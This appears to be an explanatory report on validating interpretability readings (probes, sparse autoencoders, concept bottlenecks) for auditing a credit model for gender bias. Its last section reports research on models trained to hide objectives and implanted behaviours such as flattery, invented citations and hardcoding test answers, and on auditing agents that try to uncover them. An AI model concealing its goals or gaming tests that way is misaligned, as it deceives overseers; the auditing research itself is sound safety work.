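In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested very many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if an auditor checks all 33,732 of Steerling's named concepts for a difference between two groups of applicants at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about 1,700 false alarms even when no difference exists.

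*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its hidden states still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. It is harder to rule out results that are clearly better than guessing but no better than the same analysis would give on a random network. A probe can produce such results because a random network still turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different lists of numbers, and the probe can learn from its training labels which list goes with which kind of review. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy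 of the network and using the result as the baseline. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

The baseline matters more for claims about what the model has learned than for claims about what the probe can detect. If a gender probe scores 94% on the trained credit model and 90% on a randomised copy, the probe is still a good way to tell whether a profile describes a woman. But the 94% is poor evidence that the credit model has learned to represent gender, since most of the accuracy comes from words in the profile that even a randomised network would pass along.

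In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with their trained weights replaced by random ones. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder and used its descriptions to work out which words activated each feature.

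In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where each word received a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore seem to depend only on a word having the same representation each time, which is also true in a random network. In the smallest model, however, the random versions scored lower, and earlier work by Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in single-layer models.

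### Random parts inside a trained autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary at random directions. In another they gave the encoder, which sets how active each feature is, fixed random weights. In a milder version they trained the dictionary but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

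The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Rebuilding is the share of variation in the hidden states that the autoencoder captures. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

| Version | Rebuilding | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
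| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

An autoencoder with a fully random dictionary scored 0.70 on a test of detecting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, the same as the trained autoencoder. Guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The machine-written descriptions were almost as accurate when the dictionary was kept near its random start (0.88) as they were for the trained autoencoder (0.90).

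Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That is fair, but the "random" version that does best is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, while two unrelated directions in a hidden state of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Its encoder also learned freely. In versions where a part was truly fixed, rebuilding and editing both got clearly worse.

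The encoder matters most for a label because it determines which texts activate a feature. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Together with the results from random Pythia models, this suggests that a high description score is some evidence that the encoder has learned a pattern in its inputs, but weak evidence that the language model had to learn anything to produce that pattern.

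Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the true directions. They made each data point, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Some directions appeared often and most were rare, as in real models. Four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation, which would normally look respectable, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

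TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so the method can work. But that test set the number of active features to its true value, which nobody knows for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when that setting rose from 20 to 50. An auditor looking for a rare concept, such as membership of a small religious group, should therefore not rely on finding a feature for it in somebody else's dictionary.

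### Tests that random networks fail

Both studies leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activate each feature and found that, in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature labelled "debt" that responds only to the word "debt" could come from either kind of network, but one that also responds to "owes", "arrears" and "behind on payments" is more likely to reflect something the model has learned.

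Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed two tests that clearly separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They worked with image models and with photographs in which people had marked the concepts, such as a bird's striped belly. The first test finds the small group of features whose activity best matches each marked concept. The second uses pairs of images that differ in only one concept and checks whether the matched features switch on and off as they should:

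$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

*Δ*<sub>add</sub> is the change in the share of inputs where at least one feature for the added concept is active, and *Δ*<sub>rem</sub> is the same for the removed concept. A bank could run this test on 100 profiles by changing "male" to "female". If features for "female" were active in 70 more profiles and features for "male" were active in 60 fewer, the score would be 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3, out of a possible 2.

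Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on the second test. On the first, they scored well below trained ones but above zero, because a large dictionary always contains some chance matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an untrained autoencoder's score. An older measure, which compares how the original and rewritten states group similar images, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained one.

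The two tests sometimes disagreed. On the bird images, one type of autoencoder matched the annotations better as its dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features, while its response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained features that occur with a concept in ordinary photographs but don't change with it when nothing else in the image changes. A gender reading that partly measures occupation has the same fault.

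Easier measures are not a safe substitute. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared standard measures of interpretability for image autoencoders with a description score they had checked in a user survey. The standard measures correlated neither with that score nor with one another, so they lack what measurement theory calls convergent validity. Both studies used images, and their results may not carry over exactly to text. However, an edit test is easier with text because changing one word leaves the rest of a profile untouched.

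### Stability across training runs

If an auditor trains a second autoencoder on the same hidden states with a different random start, it may have no feature that matches the first one's "gender" feature. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random start among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

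An observation by Korznikov and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They noticed that the rebuilding error soon stops improving during training, while the dictionary's directions are still close to where they started. If that is common, two runs with different starting points could easily produce different dictionaries that rebuild the hidden state equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deepest problem in the field, because collecting more data does not help choose between incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

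For an audit, whether two features produce the same readings matters more than whether they have the same direction. The auditor can find the best "gender" feature, or the best small group of features, in each dictionary and check whether they rank a new set of profiles in the same order. A concept bottleneck avoids part of this problem because training ties each named concept to its label in every run. The concept's direction could still differ between runs, and so could the amount of gender information in unnamed concepts.

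Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature's recurrence across runs does not by itself validate its label. A feature that responds to the word "nurse" could appear in every run and be wrongly labelled "gender" each time.

### Separating one concept from its neighbours

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether common methods can isolate concepts when the right answers are known. They generated over 380,000 sentences and labelled each for four concepts: tense, voice (active or passive), sentiment, and subject area. They could also control how often two concepts occurred together, for example by adding more positive sentences about science.

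Probes identified the concepts best. Their accuracy declined once the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed about 0.5, but they still outperformed nearly all the alternatives up to about 0.9. An auditor who already knows which concept to measure should therefore probably start with a probe or a direction built from labelled examples. An autoencoder is probably better used to look for concepts nobody has thought of.

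The autoencoders seemed to separate the concepts well. Most features carried information about only one of them, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that best matched each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. They define selectivity as

$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|},$$

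where *Δ*<sub>ii</sub> is the effect on the intended concept and the sum adds up the effects on all the unrelated ones. A score of 1 means that the unintended effects together are as large as the intended one.

In Gemma 2, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on the type of autoencoder and the training data. A score of 0.25 means the unintended effects add up to about four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other categories, though, so each effect may be fairly small. Some individual features were much more selective than the average. The edits also pushed features far outside their normal range, and gentler edits might be more selective.

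Still, the finding is a warning for any audit that uses steering, because a feature that responds only to gender can shift other concepts when the auditor changes it. One possible explanation, which Mueller and colleagues mention from other work, is that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

Mueller and colleagues also found that steering two features at once had almost exactly the same effect as steering each one separately and adding the results. In principle, an auditor could use this to correct the problem. If a step towards "woman" also lowers the reading for job security by a known amount, the auditor could make a second edit to raise it again, then repeat the slope measurement. They did not test this correction.

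### The order of the checks

Some of these checks take minutes and can rule out a reading before the auditor spends money on the others. For a gender reading in the credit model, a sensible order is:

1. **State the claim.** The auditor writes down whether the reading should show that a profile describes a woman, that the model represents her gender, or that her gender affects the rating. The first claim does not need a random network as a baseline, but the second does.

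2. **Try the reading on new texts.** These should include each type of gender cue and some deliberately difficult cases, such as a male nurse or a woman who mentions her husband's income. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence, and one that survives difficult counterexamples as stronger.

3. **Measure reliability.** The auditor rewords the profiles, then rebuilds the direction from a different set of examples or a new training run. If the reading changes a lot, there is no point in going further, because an unstable number cannot agree with anything else.

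4. **Run the random controls.** The same procedure on a randomised copy of the model, and on random directions or an untrained autoencoder, gives the score to beat.

5. **Vary gender and its correlates separately.** If occupation moves the reading as much as gender does, the auditor should rebuild it from examples in which the two are unrelated, and repeat the earlier checks.

6. **Compare with a second instrument.** Ideally this includes people who read a sample of the profiles, because two automatic methods can share the same mistake.

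7. **Check what steering changes.** Before reporting a slope, the auditor takes readings for debt, income and employment with and without the gender edit. If those also move, the slope is the effect of a mixture of concepts, and its label should name the mixture.

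## What can a concept list miss?

A gender reading can pass all of these checks and the audit can still miss gender, because the model may also represent it in places the reading does not cover. Suppose the bank's model has an additive bottleneck, and "Bad" leads "Good" by 0.4 for one woman. The auditor splits that lead into its parts:

| Part | Contribution to the lead of "Bad" |
|---|---|
| Named concepts (including +0.02 from gender) | +0.6 |
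| Unnamed concepts | −0.5 |
| Residual | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.4 |

Gender may contribute far more than the measured 0.02. The unnamed concepts and the residual have a combined size of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, twice the lead, and nobody has established what they contain. The −0.5 might consist of +0.4 from gender and −0.9 from everything else. Removing all of gender's influence would then take the lead from 0.4 to −0.02 and change the rating to "Good". The same figures also fit a model in which gender adds only 0.02, so they don't show whether gender affected the rating.

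### Concepts nobody listed

Anyone writing a concept list has to guess what the model will use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that these lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and people rarely know which concepts a future task will need. In one experiment, models identified bird species in photographs, with labels for only 22 traits. A model that based its answers on those traits alone was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that could also use 500 unnamed outputs.

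Language models also learn concepts that aren't on the list. For example, Guide Labs found a concept for typing errors among Steerling's unnamed concepts. In a loan application, typing errors could easily be clues to the applicant's education or first language, and an auditor who read only the contributions of named concepts would not see that the model was responding to those errors.

### Concepts that a reading only partly captures

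Even if gender is on the list, the variable that measures it may respond to only some signs of gender. For example, the variable may respond to pronouns and little else, or a sparse autoencoder may have split gender across several features.

Some features have a shape that no single direction can capture. Engels and colleagues found that small language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. If January is at the top, each month's height on the circle is

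$$\text{reading} = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right),$$

where *m* counts the months after January. January reads 1 and July reads −1, but April and October both read 0. An auditor using this direction could not tell whether the model treats April and October differently. A second direction at right angles to the first would separate them.

The circle also makes steering harder. A straight step from January towards July passes through the centre, where no month lies, so the model has to process a state it would rarely produce by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods for finding planes and curved surfaces as well as single directions. The circle shows that such features exist, but not how many predictions depend on them.

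### Variables that carry more than their label

A concept variable can also carry information that its label does not describe, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on images that included no 4s or 5s to estimate the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. Both true labels were always "no", so they could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that saw only the two probabilities distinguished odd from even with 69% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The probabilities varied with how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, and that resemblance carried some information about whether the digit was odd or even.

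The first network had learned its concepts without knowing what the second would predict. Leakage gets worse when a model learns concepts and predictions together and a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and had models predict whether at least two were true. A network given the true values of only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A bottleneck with variables for the same two reached 0.999. Its variables had each taken on information about the missing concept and predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

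Giving the model a spare unnamed variable did not reliably fix this, because the variable captured the missing concept in only some training runs. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that one of the named concepts appeared more important than it was. The experiment was tiny, but the bank could face a similar problem. If gender is missing from the list, variables such as "career break" or "part-time work" may come to encode gender.

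*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that recognises men by storing the name of a basketball team in its variable for "young". An auditor would see a contribution from age and might have no reason to suspect anything else.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's reading and its true value each tell us about the outcome. For concept *i*, their score is

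$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome *y*, and *I* is how much knowing the reading *ĉ*<sub>i</sub> or the true value *c*<sub>i</sub> reduces it. If an applicant's true debt removes 20% of the uncertainty about the rating and the "debt" reading removes 35%, the score is 0.15, so the reading must contain information about something besides debt. A similar score measures whether two readings share more information with each other than the true concepts do.

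Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from the lists for five datasets and trained models with three levels of emphasis on the concept labels. Leakage was higher with the shortened list in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Leakage also occurs with a complete list if the last layer is too simple for the task. Suppose debt should count against applicants only when their income is low. A weighted sum of debt and income can't express that rule, so training may push the model to adjust its "debt" reading according to income. Steerling's logits are also weighted sums, so training may push it in the same way.

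Checking how accurately a model detects its concepts will not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues tested two models with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%. When they replaced the readings with the true concept values, the first model did as well as its last layer could have. The second fell 30 percentage points short because its last layer had come to rely on the extra information in the readings.

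A leakage score is more reliable as a sign that leakage exists than as a measure of how much there is. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a related measure mostly on artificial data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes a simpler test. The auditor picks the concepts whose true values are least related to the outcome, then trains one classifier on those values and another on the model's readings of the same concepts. If the readings predict the outcome much better, they are leaking. Both approaches need correctly labelled profiles.

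### Meanings people have no word for

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that because people and machines divide up the world differently, researchers should invent words for machine concepts. One of their examples is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, which surprised top players. Another is a study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts unfamiliar to people from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

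This evidence transfers only partly to language models, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a long enough description in ordinary words could cover any concept. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as descriptions of a house would be if we had no word for it.

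Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to the small language model Gemma-3-4B. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, so that using it to request a kind of answer produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not learned the invented word, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4.

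This shows that a familiar word can affect models in a way that no human reader would expect. It does not show that the models have ideas people don't, since brevity is an ordinary concept. The unexpected effect is a reason to be careful with labels that a language model has written, because "lack" would have been a poor label for a variable that shortens answers.

A variable that nobody can describe is a practical problem for an audit, even if its effect is easy to measure. The bank's rule forbids the use of gender, and the auditor cannot apply that rule to a variable whose meaning is unknown.

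### How complete is a list?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, score a list by how much of a model's accuracy it preserves. They train a small network to rebuild the model's hidden state from the concept readings alone, then let the model finish its prediction from the rebuilt state. With *A* standing for accuracy, the completeness score is

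$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97. This score corresponds to 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89% accuracy.

The number of concepts on a list is a poor measure of its completeness. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows whether every concept but one is present can still only guess the answer, so a list missing one concept scores 0 for completeness.

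A high score shows that the readings contain enough information to recover correct answers, but some of that information may have leaked in from outside the named concepts. The score also compares overall accuracy rather than individual decisions. If the original model and the concept version are both 90% accurate but never err on the same applicant, the score is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of applicants. An auditor who wants to explain the model's decisions should also measure how often the two versions agree.

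In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) present CT-CBM, a method that builds a text classifier by adding concepts until little is left unexplained. A small language model tags each text with topics, and a clustering program groups the tags into candidate concepts. The method scores each candidate by multiplying its importance to the original classifier by how easily a direction in the hidden states detects it. It starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts.

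They then train two versions of the classifier, one that predicts from the concepts alone and one that also has a residual channel. If the concepts-only version falls more than 5% short of the other, they add more concepts and train again. Once the gap is small enough, they discard the residual channel.

On news articles, the method needed 12 concepts for a classifier based on BERT, compared with 41 for two rival methods. Accuracy was 90.6%, against 91.0% for the original classifier. On medical abstracts, the method stopped at 15 concepts with an accuracy of 56.7%, although the original classifier reached 62.7%. It can stop despite this gap because its stopping rule compares the two new versions with each other, not with the original classifier.

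The 5% tolerance is also large for a bank. If the version with the residual rates 9,000 of 10,000 applicants correctly, the method may stop when the concepts-only version rates 8,550 correctly. The 450 additional errors could fall mostly on one group. Bhan and colleagues use the residual channel partly to reduce leakage during training. But they train the concepts and the classifier together, so testing for leakage would still be worthwhile before calling the list complete.

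### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Published figures for how well sparse autoencoders rebuild hidden states can look almost perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B capture 99.96% of the variation in the model's hidden states. But nearly all of that variation lies along one direction, which the autoencoders rebuild almost exactly. If *w* is the share of variation along that direction, then

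$$\frac{\text{share missed outside the direction}}{\text{share missed overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen this ratio is about 890, which implies that the direction holds about 99.9% of the variation. The autoencoders miss 33% of the remaining variation, which, according to the study, carries the content of the text. Across the models tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active features missed between 12% and 33% of this remainder. A modified design reduced the error by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models.

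A larger dictionary may not recover everything either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides an autoencoder's reconstruction error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original hidden state and a part that it cannot. An autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well, and produced features harder to interpret, than one trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable part may therefore contain fewer concepts that a larger dictionary could recover.

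Some of the content a concept list misses may not affect the model's output, so missing a third of the content need not make a third of the predictions wrong. To measure the effect, researchers run the rest of the model from the rebuilt hidden state and record how much worse it predicts the next word. *Tree SAE* (2026) does this over 128,000 tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against ranking autoencoders by rebuilding error alone, because ranking them by their effect on prediction can give a different order.

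The bank's auditor should run the same substitution on loan profiles and compare the ratings. If the lead of "Bad" falls from 0.4 to −0.1 when the model uses the rebuilt state, the part missing from that state contributed 0.5 to the lead, and a list of active features could not explain the original rating even if the labels were good.

### Looking for gender in the unaccounted parts

In the example at the start, the auditor can train probes to predict gender from the unnamed part and from the residual, using several thousand profiles. The profiles should include men and women in the same occupations, so that a probe can't succeed by using occupation to guess gender. A flexible probe is useful alongside a linear one because gender may not lie along a single direction. If the probes can predict gender, the gender information in the unnamed part or the residual could be affecting the rating,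 but the auditor still has to show that it does.

For that, the auditor changes the applicant's gender in the text, keeps everything else the same, and compares the contributions. The result might look like this:

| Part | Woman | Same profile, man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender concept | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Other named concepts | +0.58 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| Unnamed concepts | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
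| Residual | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Lead of "Bad" | +0.40 | −0.02 | 0.42 |

The woman gets "Bad" and the man gets "Good". The variable labelled "gender" accounts for less than 5% of the difference, and almost all the rest comes through unnamed concepts. The auditor can confirm this by putting the man's unnamed part into the woman's calculation and changing nothing else. The lead of "Bad" over "Good" in her calculation then falls to 0.00. To find out which unnamed concepts are responsible, the auditor can swap them one at a time, starting with those that differ most between the two versions.

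When the cues for gender are too subtle to edit in the text, the auditor can estimate a gender direction within the unnamed part, remove it, and check whether ratings change more than they do after removing random directions of the same size. As with any late edit, the test is worth repeating in earlier layers.

### What a null finding supports

On its own, the contribution of 0.02 shows only that the variable labelled "gender" added 0.02 to this applicant's lead at the last step. It does not show that the model ignored her gender, or that the variable would add equally little for someone else.

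The case is stronger if the probes find no gender information in the unaccounted parts and changing gender cues in the text doesn't change the ratings. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cues the auditor changed and the kinds of profile tested, and its strength depends on the number of pairs tested. If no rating changes in 300 pairs, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 1%. The usual rule for this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of pairs. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 pairs with no changes.

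A small remainder is reassuring but doesn't strictly limit gender's influence. An unnamed contribution of −0.05 could consist of +1.00 from gender and −1.05 from something else. The auditor can look for this by adding up the absolute values of the individual unnamed contributions. The residual has no components to add up, so only a test that changes gender can rule out cancellation there.

High average coverage can also hide poor coverage of the cases where gender would matter most. Suppose the named concepts cover 95% of the prediction for 9,000 clear-cut applicants and 45% for 1,000 borderline ones. The average is 90%, but coverage is lowest for the borderline applicants, whose ratings a small influence is most likely to change.

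Completeness scores have the same weakness when one outcome is rare. Suppose 90% of applicants belong in the "Good" category and the model is 95% accurate. If the predictions made from the concepts are always "Good", they are right for 90% of applicants. With chance at 50%, the completeness score is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.89, although the concepts explain none of the "Bad" ratings. Yeh and colleagues define a separate score for each class, which would reveal this failure. The bank should also ask for separate scores for women and men, and for applicants near the line between the two ratings.

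### Can a partial list still support positive findings?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are useful, and points out that human experts often explain their decisions only in part. This is a good argument for an auditor when the finding comes from changing the concept. If changing only the applicant's gender changes the model's answer from "Good" to "Bad", the model depends on gender in that case, even if the list is missing other concepts.

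Leakage makes a positive contribution weaker evidence. If the variable labelled "gender" adds 0.5 to the lead, the variable did have that effect at the last step, but it may have been carrying information about occupation, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is biased by gender. A contribution from "career break" may also be partly an effect of gender, in which case the auditor could miss a real bias.

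Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage is harmless if the model keeps the extra information separate from the part of each variable that represents its named concept. In the bird experiment, the leaky model had 500 unnamed outputs to hold the extra information, and its training added a penalty for wrong answers when it received the true concept values. For each species, it shared an average of 4.31 of its five largest weights with the model restricted to named traits. Two training runs of the restricted model shared 4.45. Without the added penalty, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the restricted model.

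These results show that a leaky model can give its named concepts much the same weights as a restricted one, but not that each reading carries only its own concept. Two models could give "career break" the same weight while only one mixed gender into the reading. Parisini and colleagues take a stricter view, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local tissue sample. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may encode that information in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who reads the tumour grade then cannot supervise the decision. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model when the available concepts cannot predict the outcome well enough and nobody can supply more.

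The bank can use a positive finding without settling that dispute. The auditor can change gender in the text while keeping occupation fixed, then do the reverse. If the "gender" contribution responds only to gender, and the rating changes with it, the finding holds even though the list is incomplete. If the contribution also changes with occupation, the auditor should report the effect of the text edit without using the "gender" label.

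## Do concept readings help auditors find and predict behaviour?

The bank's auditor can already question the model and edit the loan profiles. Concept readings require extra access and time, so they should either help the auditor find faults they would miss with questions and edits alone, or improve predictions of how the model will treat the next applicant. Researchers test this by comparing the same auditor's results with and without a tool.

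### What a fair comparison needs

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of writing whatever a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) would rate highly. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then had teams who didn't know it investigate the model. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The audit used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

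So people can use such features to find something a model conceals. It is harder to tell how much the features added, because the audit also involved other methods, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of its users. The same people also cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer.

Later studies mostly use language model agents as auditors, since an agent can start fresh any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

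There is a mathematical limit on what any tool can add. In the notation of Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, *D* is the set of questions and answers the auditor has seen, *V* is any explanation the model gave, *W* is the tool's output, and *Y* is the model's yes-or-no decision on a new input *X*. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

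*I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision for someone who already knows everything else. If the output only restates the transcript, *I* is zero and so is the gain. The gain can't be negative for an ideal auditor, who would ignore a useless tool. Real auditors don't always do this, and several did worse with a tool than without one.

An auditor can also improve for reasons unrelated to the tool's readings. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors transcripts of how the target model had behaved on a related benchmark. The auditors then provoked much more cheating on coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for cheating rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the effect remained when the auditors received only the benchmark's abstract, so they had mainly benefited from being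 told what to look for. A good control for a concept tool would be to give auditors output of the same kind and length from an unrelated model.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from sample conversations and two from invented documents that describe it. The models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them not to, using either example answers that don't reveal it or a stricter method that also penalises confessions.

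The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can talk with the target, and in all but one of the 13 configurations it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that one of them describes the behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per target model, so every rate in this table comes from 896 runs.

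| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three prompting tools, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with inputs from a second model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with inputs from a second model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
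| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same prompting tools were very useful when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results, but they did not help when the agent had to think up the inputs itself.

Five configurations used the model's internals: sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which turns a hidden state from an intermediate layer into scores for the next token. These tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the success rate averaged 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone and 86.6% with the best prompting tool.

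For models trained on conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference after the milder training. After the stricter training, they lowered success by more than three points for both groups. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little for any group.

Sparse autoencoders did make a large difference in one case. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did better still with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with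 each of two prompting tools.

### Evidence that an auditor does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a language model the true behaviour and asked whether each piece of a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that agents often don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a second model, the agent never used text completion.

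A tool can also distract an agent from a better line of inquiry. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent spent its time investigating. In runs where the agent had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

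The most serious difficulty with concept readings is turning a label into a hypothesis. For example, one group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the actual behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for cheating on tests.

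The bank could easily run into the same difficulty. An auditor who already suspects gender bias will notice a feature labelled "maternity leave" in a loan profile, but someone reading fifty features at every position without a suspicion may miss it. It would help to group related features and turn each group into a question the auditor can ask the model.

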